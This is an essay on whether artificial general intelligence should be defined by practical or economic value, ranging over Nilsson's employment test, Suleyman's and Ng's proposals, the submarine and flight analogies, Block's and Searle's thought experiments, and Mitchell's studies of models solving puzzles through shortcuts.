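The best-known definition of this kind is in OpenAI's charter, which refers to "most economically valuable work", but the idea is older. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", in which programs must do the jobs people ordinarily do. Researchers would measure progress by the fraction of these jobs that machines could do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces his sample list, which he took from an American job-listing service. It includes computer programmer, paralegal, proofreader, roofer's helper, dishwasher, and marriage and family counsellor. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of these jobs. He replied by asking what else human-level AI could mean, since humans do all of them.

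Nilsson then relaxed the test. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) notes that he asked only whether machines could take over a job, whether or not anyone had let them, partly because many jobs will disappear, as buggy-whip making did. MIRI suggests listing economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's licence. It concedes that probably no single person could pass them all, but expects that an AGI could train itself in each skill much faster than people do. This version would be easier to run than a trial in thousands of workplaces, but it again measures performance on exams rather than on the job itself.

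Nilsson proposed building general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a separate machine for each job. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) adopted this as a pragmatic goal in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. They thought human intelligence was too varied for anyone to build a detailed measuring system at that stage, and a high-level goal was the most they could agree on.

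The roboticist Rodney Brooks considers only two jobs in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*. The first is done by a robot that helps an old man go on living at home. It has to tell relatives from strangers at the door, lift his frail body out of bed, and work out what he means by "the red thing over there" as he begins to forget nouns. If he wets the bed and asks the robot not to tell his children, it has to decide whether to keep the secret.

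Brooks's second job, which needs no body, is to design a dialysis ward, where machines clean the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed. The planning system must settle the layout, equipment and staffing, account for how patients will experience the ward, and then explain and revise its choices in conversation with the client. Hospitals have built many such wards, but Brooks stipulates that this is the first ever, so that the task represents something entirely new to humanity. He chose both jobs because they demand broad competence, and says most other occupations would have served as well. His test therefore depends on novelty and breadth at least as much as on value.

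Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test in *The Coming Wave* (2023). He would give an AI $100,000 and see whether it could make $1 million in a few months by selling things online, with very little human help. The machine would have to spot a product people want, find a manufacturer, negotiate and market the goods. The result would be hard to dispute because it is a sum of money. But luck affects profits, and a machine could also make money by fraud. And if ten thousand copies of a successful seller entered the same market, they would compete away one another's profits and most would fail the test, although each would be as able as the original.

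In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test". Like Turing's test, it has a judge, but this judge designs several days of work that a remote employee might do with a browser and video calls. For example, the candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person. In the Loebner Prize, a competition based on Turing's test, imitating human typing errors had helped a program fool the judges, and Ng would rather test for something useful.

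Ng would keep the work secret until the test begins, so developers couldn't tune a model to it the way they do, at least indirectly, with published benchmarks. He would welcome even a contest that every machine failed, because he thinks exaggerated talk of AGI scares students away from whole fields and misleads executives about what to invest in. However, he doesn't specify how many different jobs a machine must do to count as general, and a judge who tested only call-centre work would learn only how well the machine does that work.

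### Useful work with or without AGI

By April 2025, AI had beaten world champions at chess and Go and reached gold-medal level in international olympiads for mathematics and programming. In *The Second Half*, the AI researcher Shunyu Yao (2025) observed that the world had nevertheless not changed much, judging by economics and GDP. Yao called this the "utility problem" and attributed it to differences between tests and work. In a typical benchmark, a system receives a task, works on it alone and is graded on the result, whereas someone in customer service has to keep talking to the customer. Benchmarks also treat tasks as independent and average the scores. A software engineer at Google gets better at fixing a body of code as she comes to know it, but a test that starts afresh with every task does not measure that kind of improvement.

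Yao concludes that researchers should design evaluations around real-world usefulness and then build whatever methods those evaluations require. This is the fourth step of the practical-value argument, and Yao reaches it without defining intelligence. The evidence from GDP is weaker than the point about benchmarks, because GDP mostly counts what people pay for, so it largely misses free help with a letter or a worrying symptom. Financial markets may also provide evidence, since Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported that economists would expect imminent explosive growth to show up in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

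Huang has seemed to dismiss the subject of AGI. On Nvidia's earnings call of 26 August 2026, an analyst asked about OpenAI's expectation of having an internal system it could call AGI by the end of the year. According to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter*, Huang answered, "For many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI." PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Says AI Is Already Productive, Not Just Promising* (2026) quotes him as calling the debate "kind of senseless" and reports that, for him, the real test is whether AI does useful work and generates profit.

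Huang's phrase "for many tasks" removes the generality from artificial general intelligence (AGI). PCWPlus' *Jensen Huang szerint már itt van az AGI* remarks that he also has an interest in the matter. Nvidia sells computing power, and he told investors that more of it would produce more profitable tokens, the small units of text that AI companies process and charge for. He could still be right about useful work, but he has a reason to treat it as the same thing as profit. In March he had made a similar claim about AGI when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked whether an AI could build a billion-dollar company, though he admitted that even 100,000 AI agents could not build Nvidia.

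A more careful defence treats AGI as a kind of product. The philosopher Shannon Vallor had compared general intelligence to phlogiston, a substance that chemists once wrongly believed in. 4gravitons, in *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, largely accepts this as a point about science, since intelligence consists of many separate capabilities. But "word processor" also covers many capabilities, and everybody knows what one is. Offices in the 1960s employed large numbers of people, mostly women, to do what the software now does. On this account, an AGI would be a machine that does enough intellectual tasks, well enough, that employers use it instead of hiring people. It would not have to do all of them, just as the word processor changed secretarial work without taking over everything a secretary did. This makes the term usable but leaves its boundary vague, because "enough"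 depends on what employers decide.

### The case for specialists

One general machine may not be the best way to get useful work done. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, recommend specialised systems instead. They argue that even people are not general. They say Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because programs that are not very hard to write can beat him. People still do a great deal of valuable work, which suggests that a machine could be extremely useful without being general.

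Their main argument is that a system with limited training and computing power has less for each task when it divides them among many, and that learning one task can damage its performance on another. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and succeeded because its design and training were aimed at that problem. They doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry would match a specialist at predicting protein shapes.

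The "no free lunch" theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues also cite, gives their argument little support because people care about very few of the problems it averages over. The problems people do care about overlap. Reading, arithmetic and planning come up in most office jobs, so a system that learns them once can use them many times. Goldfeder and colleagues partly allow for this by accepting that a general system could match a specialist if it developed specialised internal parts. This makes their claim hard to refute, since any successful general system might turn out to have such parts.

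They propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has this if it can learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they can't. Testers would measure how fast the system learns new skills. This is close to Chollet's definition, but without his comparison with human performance or the word "general". They object to the definition in OpenAI's charter because testers would have to keep up with a growing list of tasks, whereas speed of learning is a single quantity.

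A tester who wants to measure speed of learning still has to choose which skills to time. Among tasks that humans cannot do, Goldfeder and colleagues count only those with "utility", to exclude an infinite number of useless ones. They acknowledge that they have not defined the word. They mention economic value and agreement within society as possible definitions and leave the choice to others.

### Three senses of value

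In these proposals, "value" can mean at least three things. Market price is what someone will pay for a solution. Benefit is how much better off the solution makes people, whether or not they pay for it. Importance to a field is how much a result changes what specialists in that field know or can do.

The price of a solution often differs from its benefit. A cure for a disease of the very poor may do enormous good but sell for little because the patients have no money. An automated trader that reacts a millisecond before its rivals may earn a lot of money, mostly at their expense. Benefit also depends on whether anyone uses the solution. An excellent plan for a dialysis ward helps no one if it is never used, though it may still show that the planner was capable.

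OpenAI, Nilsson and Suleyman all use economic measures, but they count different things. Nilsson's fraction of jobs gives a geographer the same weight as a retail salesperson, although far more people work in shops than in geography. OpenAI's charter doesn't specify whether "most" work means most tasks, most hours or most wages. Suleyman counts only revenue. Brooks's home-care robot is meant mainly to support the old man's dignity and independence, benefits that aren't measured in money.

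### Changing the weights

The toy case from Legg and Hutter's measure makes the disagreement with the test view precise. Agent A scored 1 in the simplest of the three environments and 0 in the other two. Agent B scored 0.4 in the simplest and 1 in the other two, and had the higher total after the scores were weighted by simplicity.

Now suppose that the simplest environment is keeping a premature baby's incubator at the right temperature, and that the other two are harder puzzles with little use. Someone who weights the environments by value might give the incubator 0.9 and each puzzle 0.05:

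- Agent A: 0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.9
- Agent B: 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.46

The ranking reverses, although neither agent has changed. Both views can use the same figures for how well each agent does in each environment, but they weight the environments differently.

A small change in the weights can be enough for A to win. A wins whenever the incubator has more than 0.625 of the total weight, and the simplicity weights already give the simplest environment about 0.57 (1/2 out of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8).

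Agent A is also, in effect, a thermostat. A hospital would be right to buy A rather than B, but hardly anyone would call A more intelligent. Weighting problems by their value is the right way to choose a machine but a strange way to define intelligence, because a simple device can score very well if the one thing it does matters enough. Nilsson and Brooks avoid this result by requiring a machine to do many jobs or broad ones, but that requirement comes from the idea of intelligence, not value.

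### Proofs with almost no price

In November 2026, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. The proof has almost no market value, because anyone can use a published theorem for free and patent law generally doesn't cover theorems. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a charity, had offered $1 million for a proof, but as a reward rather than as payment for any use of it. Suleyman's test would therefore rank the system that found the proof below a competent retailer.

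Judging the proof by its importance to the field leads to the opposite conclusion. Mathematicians had proved many theorems by assuming the hypothesis was true, and those theorems now stand without the assumption. Any benefit to everyone else may take decades to appear, if it ever does. Supporters of the practical-value view can therefore count the proof as a great achievement only if they let mathematicians, as well as customers, judge its value.

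It can be difficult to work out how much of that value to credit to the machine. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November, as Kagan-Kans (2026) recounts in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. But the committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof, according to *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). This does not change the result's importance to physics, but it means the AI contributed less than the proof alone might have suggested.

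These proofs also support the third premise of the practical-value argument better than any commercial example. A computer can confirm that a formal proof is valid even if people disagree about whether its author thinks. Few jobs on Nilsson's list produce work that others can check as completely.

### An attack that made a design worthless

HAWK was a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures, which let a recipient confirm who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its designers meant it to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Each bit of key strength doubles the attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits,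 for example, cuts the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (PostQuantum.com, 2026).

The attack on HAWK produced nothing to sell and made years of other people's work worthless, but it was still very useful to know about because nobody had deployed the scheme yet. Otherwise, governments and companies might have adopted HAWK and then had to replace it, or might have gone on trusting signatures that an enemy could forge. Nobody can reliably estimate the value of avoiding this harm, since it depends on whether HAWK would have become a standard and how soon someone else would have found the flaw.

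If a criminal had used the same model to find the attack after banks had adopted HAWK, the same reasoning would have done great damage. A measure of benefit would count the first discovery as positive and the second as negative, even though the model's ability would be identical. Two years of expert review had missed the attack, which is better evidence of that ability than whether the discovery helped or hurt anyone.

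The case also counts against a strong preference for specialised systems. Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, found a cryptographic flaw that human specialists had overlooked. A system trained only on cryptography might have found it sooner or more cheaply, but finding the flaw didn't require building one.

### When machines do the work and the price falls

An agent's success can also lower the market price of the problem it solves, and with it the agent's score. Suppose that solving the three problems in the toy case earns $90, $5 and $5, which gives the weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Agent A is cheap to copy, so every hospital soon has a copy and the price of incubator control falls to $5. Each problem then has a weight of one third. A's score drops from 0.9 to 0.33 while B's rises from 0.46 to 0.8, which reverses the ranking again.

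The babies are as warm as before, and the hospitals have $85 more to spend. The benefit to people has held steady or grown while the price has fallen sharply. Anyone who judges a machine by current prices will therefore tend to undervalue whatever machines have already made cheap. McCorduck made a similar complaint about critics who stopped counting checkers as thinking once a computer could play it. Here, though, the measured value falls with the market price, even if nobody changes their mind about what the machine does.

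Julian Togelius, a computer scientist who has written a short book about AGI, bases a general objection on such cases. In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* (2025), he first states the economic definition in its strongest form. An AGI would do a large majority, say 90%, of economically important tasks that don't require handling physical things. It would need little instruction and compete with an average professional on speed, cost and quality. Togelius considers this the most defensible definition available but still calls it "irredeemably broken".

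Togelius objects that the list of important tasks depends on the technology of the day. Highly trained monks copied manuscripts by hand until the printing press replaced them. Typesetting stopped being a viable job after desktop publishing arrived, and computers now check spelling. Each time, people found new things to want and new work to do. Togelius argues that if the definition means whatever tasks were important before the latest machines, humanity has already reached AGI several times.

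That last step goes too far, because the definition concerns one system. Many inventions together may have replaced most of what people did for pay several centuries ago, but no single machine has ever taken over most of an economy's intellectual work. The printing press, for example, did only one of the tasks that scholars did.

Togelius argues more convincingly against the two obvious ways to repair the definition. One is to freeze the list of tasks at a date, for example those that were valuable in January 2025, but then AGI would mean something else a year later. The other is to require a system to do today's valuable tasks and all future ones. Nobody could ever confirm that a system had met this standard, because they would have to wait decades to find out what the new tasks were.

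A fixed date is less of a problem than Togelius suggests. Statisticians measure inflation with a dated basket of goods, which they revise as people's habits change. The figures remain useful because people know which basket they refer to. A claim that a system can do 90% of the valuable computer tasks of January 2025 would be similarly clear, and people could check it. It would not show that the system could handle later kinds of work, so a test of learning, such as Chollet's, would still add information. Nilsson's relaxed version asks only whether machines could do a job, so a system wouldn't fail merely because the job had disappeared.

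### Whether the value belongs to the machine

Marcus objects that economic criteria measure the wrong thing. Some people have proposed calling a system AGI once it earns $100 billion in profits. He points out that the iPhone has earned Apple several times that, and nobody calls it an AGI. He thinks the share of jobs that machines displace is a better criterion but still a distraction, because it mixes facts about wages and capital with facts about cognition. For instance, the share could rise because wages went up, even if the machines stayed the same.

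The iPhone example refutes the profit criterion but not every value-based test. Apple's employees solved the problems that made the phone valuable, whereas Nilsson, Brooks and Ng require the machine to solve the problems itself. The point about wages applies more widely. Togelius's version includes cost, so a rise in professional salaries could make a system count as an AGI even though the system hadn't changed. A tester can avoid this by asking whether a machine's work is good enough, as Ng does, and treating whether it is cheaper than a person as a separate question.

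Marcus's examples reflect a broader objection, that value depends on a system's circumstances rather than on the system itself. Two identical copies of a model have the same abilities, even if a hospital uses one every day and a company keeps the other on a disconnected server. The price of their work can also fall because a competitor has released something cheaper. Similarly, typesetters didn't become less skilled when desktop publishing went on sale, although the pay for their skill fell.

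Supporters of the practical-value view can accept all this if they assign value to problems rather than to machines. They would first establish what a system can do under stated conditions, then weight each problem by its value to a specified group of people on a specified date. If prices later fell, the weights would change, but both copies of the model would keep the same record of problems solved. The toy calculation works this way, with ability in one column and weights in another.

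A similar objection applies to Legg and Hutter's definition, since its weights depend on the choice of programming language, which isn't a fact about the agent either. Choosing a language fixes those weights permanently, whereas weights based on value need regular revision. But people can argue about the value of a vaccine or a proof using evidence about who needs it and what it makes possible. It is much harder to say what evidence would favour one programming language over another.

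## Aircraft, submarines and whether the method matters

Supporters of the practical-value view judge a machine by whether it solves a problem, regardless of how. They often point out that aeroplanes don't flap their wings and submarines don't swim, yet both get people where they want to go. This comparison mixes two arguments, one about words and one about results. The people who made it famous also had other purposes.

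### Dijkstra's submarine

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the submarine remark in *The threats to computing science*, a keynote address in Austin, Texas (Dijkstra, 1984). Early in the speech he complained that the founders of computing had left the field confused about its subject. He said that John von Neumann had drawn wild analogies between computers and brains, and that Turing had looked for a way to settle whether machines can think, a question he called "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". Dijkstra gave no argument for this and moved on to another source of confusion, the early use of computers for numerical mathematics.

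Much of the speech attacks exaggerated belief in the usefulness of computers. Dijkstra mocked the "fundamental dogma" that machines can do whatever people do, only better and cheaper. His evidence was mostly anecdotal. When he tried in June to order a telephone for September, the clerk was shocked because the computer dropped orders after 30 days. He also said that the worst manuscripts he refereed always came from word processors. He compared the public's hopes for computing to the old search for an elixir of youth and a stone that makes gold.

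People now quote Dijkstra's submarine line to shift the discussion from whether machines think to what they are good for, but he was at least as sceptical about the second subject. He also cared a great deal about method. He wanted programmers to keep their programs simple enough to understand, and he complained that many of them got their excitement from not quite understanding what they were doing. Anyone who thinks only results count would therefore have difficulty claiming him as an ally.

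Dijkstra returned to the submarine in a later Dutch note, EWD1056, which van Tuyl (2012) translated as *How unimportant it is whether submarines can swim*. A magazine had asked him for an article on whether computers can think. He declined, saying the topic was as unimportant as whether submarines can swim. The editor, a sociologist, replied that he found that question very interesting too. Dijkstra tells this as a joke, but the editor had a point, because a question can be irrelevant to programmers and still interest people who study how language works. The Quotations Page's *Quotations by Author* includes a popular version of the remark, without a source, in which the question about computers is "no more interesting" than the one about submarines, but in 1984 Dijkstra had called it irrelevant.

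### Flight without feathers

Writers on AI were comparing thinking with flight well before 1984. An article that Creative Computing (1977) adapted from the anthology *Computers and Thought* observes that people built flying machines once they understood lift, even imperfectly. It suggests that if people understood how the human brain processes information, they could duplicate thinking in a computer. This version of the comparison implies that researchers should study the brain.

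In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford used flight to argue against taking human beings as the model. They wanted AI researchers to give up Turing's imitation game as a goal. The game requires hiding a machine's superior abilities, which they compared to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane.

Hayes and Ford acknowledge that copying birds once made sense. Nobody knew how birds stayed up, so an inventor who copied everything might find out which parts mattered. Flapping wings appear in Leonardo's notebooks and were still in a textbook on aeroplane design in 1911. Progress came when people pursued separate goals that didn't involve resembling a bird. The Wright brothers worked on lift, the ratio of power to weight, and control of the aircraft as separate problems, and solved them one at a time with help from box kites and launch catapults.

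Researchers discovered the airfoil, the wing shape that produces lift efficiently, by experimenting with artificial flyers, because a real bird's wing is too complex and flexible to suggest it. Once they understood the airfoil, they could recognise one in a gull's wing. Hayes and Ford expected research on computation to explain human thought in the same way. Ford kept using the comparison in later talks, suggesting that the same laws of thought apply to people, to machines and to the two working together.

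Brooks says he hears the flight argument almost weekly, and he considers its history only partly true. Otto Lilienthal, whose gliders inspired the Wrights, published a book on bird flight as the basis of aviation. Wilbur Wright noticed that birds roll by changing the angle of their wing tips. Engineers still borrow from birds, and Brooks credits the study of flying animals for the small upturned winglets on modern jets.

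The two accounts are compatible, because Wilbur Wright took a principle of control from birds without copying their feathers. The history is therefore good evidence against copying an animal in every detail, but it gives little reason to ignore the animal altogether. An AI researcher could likewise learn from how people plan without trying to build a machine that passes for a person.

### The argument about words

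Some people use the submarine to argue that "Can machines think?" only asks how to use a word. *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, compares the question with asking whether machines can fly or swim. Most English speakers say machines can fly but can't swim, because in English "swim" implies moving parts of the body and "fly" doesn't. The Russian equivalent of "swim" also applies to ships, but these differences in usage don't matter to the people who design ships and aircraft.

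Noam Chomsky held a similar view. According to Quotewise, he called such matters "questions of decision, not fact", the decision being whether to extend a word beyond its ordinary use. He joked that an Olympic long jumper's "flight" is only an order of magnitude shorter than a champion chicken's.

The argument works when people already agree on the facts. A Russian speaker and an English speaker can know the same things about a submarine and still disagree about whether it swims, without either being wrong about the submarine itself. If two people agreed on everything an AI model can do, how it does it and how it would behave in new situations, their remaining disagreement over whether it "thinks" might be of the same kind.

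People who argue about whether a model thinks usually disagree about the facts. One usually expects it to cope with an unfamiliar problem and the other expects it to fail, and they could test who is right. The comparison with whether submarines swim doesn't show that this sort of disagreement is only about the meaning of a word.

It also doesn't show that "intelligent" is as loose a word as "swim". Russell and Norvig's chapter notes that chemists accepted the first artificial urea as urea because it had the right physical properties, but that a wine chemically identical to Château Latour wouldn't be Château Latour, because it came from the wrong place. They say there is no settled convention for artificial minds.

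People have no obligations to a submarine whether or not it swims, but they might have obligations to a machine that thinks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* points out that, in European and other traditions, moral and legal standing depends on inward states of mind as well as outward behaviour. If "thinks" implied such a state, applying the word to some machines would commit people to treating them differently, and they would need a better reason than convenience for doing so.

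### The argument about results

The argument for judging a machine by its results is that if it performs a function, how it does so doesn't matter. A submarine, for example, travels under water faster and further than any swimmer. English speakers don't say that it swims, but a navy that wants to move sailors under water has no reason to care.

The psychologist Paul Meehl's work, described in Russell and Norvig's chapter, offers a better example for AI. In the 1950s Meehl reviewed 20 studies of trained experts who predicted outcomes such as whether a student would succeed or a criminal would reoffend. In 19 of them, simple statistical methods predicted better than the experts. Adding up a few weighted numbers involves no understanding of students, but a college that wants the most accurate predictions should still prefer this method, provided that future students resemble past ones.

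The argument shows that once people have defined a function, how a machine works is irrelevant to whether it has performed that function. But someone still has to define the function, which is easier for a navy than for AI researchers. Performing a function successfully also isn't enough to count as intelligence, since Meehl's formulas and the incubator thermostat are useful but not intelligent.

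Hayes and Ford would have been content with that. When critics called the specialised AI programs of the time "idiot savants", Hayes and Ford answered that people should "rejoice in making useful idiot savants". They looked forward to owning several, for jobs like mowing the lawn and preparing tax returns. Being limited to one job is no more a fault in such a program than it is in a washing machine.

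### How far intelligence resembles flight

Flight has a fairly plain test of success. A machine can fly if it takes off, stays up under control and lands safely, and anyone watching can see whether it does. Its builders can also measure partial progress in metres and seconds. Some cases are borderline, such as Chomsky's long jumper, but no serious dispute about aircraft depends on them.

Intelligence has no agreed test, and the ranking of two machines can depend on the weights or puzzles that researchers choose. Anyone who says a machine has "achieved intelligence, just as aeroplanes achieved flight" is therefore assuming a threshold that nobody has agreed on.

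Brooks notes that less than a decade before the Wrights flew, Lord Kelvin and others declared heavier-than-air flight impossible, even though they had seen birds fly. He thinks they had lost heart because machines that seemed to have enough lift and power kept failing. Those machines lacked control, which the Wrights supplied. When people ask Brooks whether AI is also one insight away from success, he answers that at least a hundred such things are missing. He wrote this before the recent advances in language models, and the number was never a measurement, but his point still stands that intelligence may have many more separate parts than flight. If it does, we would learn little about the rest by solving one of them.

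The comparison does give strong support to a general science of intelligence. Aerodynamics applies to a metal wing and a feathered one alike. In its standard formula,

lift = ½ × air density × speed² × wing area × lift coefficient

the lift coefficient is a number that depends mainly on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. Doubling the speed quadruples the lift, whatever the wing is made of. Engineers could find this out only by treating lift as a real quantity that birds and machines have in common.

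Aeronautical engineers stopped trying to imitate birds but kept the concept of flight, so aircraft are a poor example for people who want to stop talking about intelligence. Hayes and Ford hoped that computer science would do for thought what aerodynamics had done for wings. *Artificial Intelligence* (1987), a paper subtitled "building birds out of beer cans", also used flying objects to propose general laws of intelligence for people and machines. Legg and Hutter's universal measure is an attempt at a measure that applies to both, but it has far less predictive power than the lift formula. Engineers can calculate a wing's lift before building it, but there is no accepted formula for predicting, from a description of an AI model, which unfamiliar problems it will solve.

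Flight also covers more than one function. Aeroplanes go faster and further than any bird, but Hayes and Ford doubted that an aeroplane would ever land on a branch or scoop a fish from the sea. Brooks writes that "a little more bird would not be all bad", noting that people still cannot fly up and perch in a tall tree, even after the Wright brothers.

The lift formula helps explain why perching is so difficult for an ordinary aeroplane. Its fixed wings produce lift only while air flows over them, and at half the speed they produce a quarter as much. A pilot can make up for some of this by tilting the wings more steeply, but beyond a certain angle the smooth airflow breaks down and the lift drops. An aeroplane slow enough to settle on a branch has therefore lost most of its lift. Someone who knew how aeroplanes stay up could have predicted this even if they had only ever seen them cruising.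 The method matters here even to a person who cares only about results, because knowing it lets them predict the aeroplane's limits.

### A table of answers and a room full of symbols

Some philosophers hold that the method matters even if a system never stops producing results. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block defends a doctrine he calls psychologism, which holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation, yet only one might be intelligent.

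Block imagines a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its answers. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Its answers are as good as an intelligent person's because intelligent people wrote them all in advance, but the machine only searches a list.

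Nobody could build Block's look-up table machine. Suppose the judge chooses among only 1,000 sensible remarks at each of 20 turns. That gives 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, possible conversations, while the Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms. This doesn't refute Block, because his claim is about what the word "intelligent" means, and for that he only has to describe the machine. Most people feel that the machine isn't intelligent. Legg and Hutter count a good enough look-up table as intelligent because they are defining a measure of success, which doesn't depend on that intuition.

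*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. An obvious weakness in that behaviour is that the table runs out after an hour. Smaller tables run out too. One that stores the sum of every pair of whole numbers below 1,000 has a million entries and gives the same answers within that range as a program that adds digit by digit. The program can also add 1,000 and 1, but the table has no entry for that sum.

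That difference is the one that matters to a user, but Block's definition of psychologism excludes it by requiring the two systems to match in every possible situation. If they did, a hospital or a bank would have no practical reason, apart from cost, to prefer one to the other. Block may be right about the concept of intelligence and still give people who care only about results no reason to look inside the machine.

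John Searle (1980) presents a thought experiment about understanding in *Minds, Brains and Programs*. A man who knows no Chinese is alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man matches the shapes of the characters to the rules and passes back the characters the rules specify. To the people outside, his answers look like a native speaker's. He has carried out the program perfectly and still doesn't understand a word. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough to produce intentionality, the quality that makes a thought be about something.

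Many critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book, might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, and that he would then be the whole system but still not understand Chinese. The two sides have different intuitions about what understanding is, and talking to the room wouldn't settle the matter because both expect it to give the same answers.

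Searle holds that only machines can think, namely brains and anything else with the same causal powers. He denies that a program alone could be enough, and compares it with a simulation of a storm, which doesn't make anyone wet. Russell and Norvig point out that a simulation of addition *is* addition, and a computer's simulated game of chess is a game of chess. Searle's argument needs thinking to be like the storm, and the comparison gives no reason to believe it is.

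Even if Searle is right, someone who passes a contract into the room and gets back a correct answer about clause nine has what they wanted. His argument matters a great deal for whether a machine has a mind and whether people could wrong it. It matters for whether the machine is useful only if a lack of understanding leads to some wrong answers, and he built the example so that it doesn't.

### Right answers by shortcuts

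The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a practical reason to look at how a system reaches its answers. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a talk at a large AI conference in 2025, she argues that systems often get the right answer for the wrong reason, by exploiting "shortcuts", or accidental patterns in a test.

Her example is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic, read clocks and name composers by tapping out answers with a hoof. A board of experts declared his abilities genuine in 1904, and he could perform without his trainer. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading tiny, involuntary changes of expression that showed him when to stop tapping. His score had been excellent,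 but he would have been no help with a sum the questioner couldn't do.

Mitchell and her collaborators looked for something similar in AI models. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid puzzles like the original ARC puzzles but simpler. Each puzzle tests one basic idea, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". The models had to complete a grid and state the rule they had used. The researchers then judged by hand whether the rule captured the intended idea, fit the examples in some other way, or was wrong.

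In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. The models received the grids as numbers, with an arbitrary code for each colour. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by colour code, and removing the first two. This rule fits every example but produced the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, where the rule is to pick the middle colour, Claude Sonnet 4 used a rule about the least frequent numbers and got the right answer by luck.

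OpenAI's o3 was slightly more accurate than people, at 75.6% against 73%. But about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The stated rules are reasonable evidence of how the models reached their answers, because they matched the grids in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined.

The gap between 27% and 7% is less certain than it looks. About 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these were shortcuts too, which is unlikely, the figure for people would be about 26%. People also saw coloured pictures, with no number codes to distract them. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts if they saw only numbers.

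Accuracy can also understate a model's ability. When the models saw the puzzles as pictures, Gemini completed only 5.8% of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 23.5%. It often found the rule but then failed at something else, such as working out the size of the grid. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that Gemini could hardly reason about these puzzles, but much of its difficulty was in reading the images.

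These models are from 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. GPT-6 Astra's notes on objects and rules in ARC-AGI-3 were much closer to what the designers of such puzzles intended. That is a reason to repeat the experiment on newer models, but it doesn't affect the argument that a score alone can't show which rule produced it.

### When the method predicts failure

A supporter of the practical-value view can accept all of Mitchell's evidence and still care only about results. Those results include future ones, so knowing how a system works is useful because it helps people predict what the system will do in cases they haven't tried, just as knowing about lift helps them predict how an aircraft will fly.

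Suppose two models each answer 95% of a test correctly. One has learnt the right rule and makes random errors in 5% of cases. The other relies on a feature found in 95% of the test questions, and answers correctly when that feature is present and wrongly when it is missing. If the feature is present in only 60% of cases in actual use, the first model still gets 95% right, but the second drops to 60%. A buyer could have foreseen this difference only by knowing the models' methods, because their test scores were identical.

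Mitchell and Martha Lewis found a drop of this kind in earlier models. Other researchers had reported that GPT-3 could match or beat people at puzzles such as "If *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *pqrs* change to?" Lewis and Mitchell kept the puzzles but used an invented alphabet, with some letters in a different order or replaced by symbols. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse, so the models' method depended on the familiar alphabet. These models are also old, but the experiment is a good pattern to follow because it turns a vague worry about "real" reasoning into a testable prediction.

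How much the method matters depends on the job. A computer can check a formal proof, so it makes no difference whether the system that wrote it had insight or tried a billion dead ends. The method also matters little if new cases closely resemble the old ones. It matters most when the cases change and nobody checks the output.

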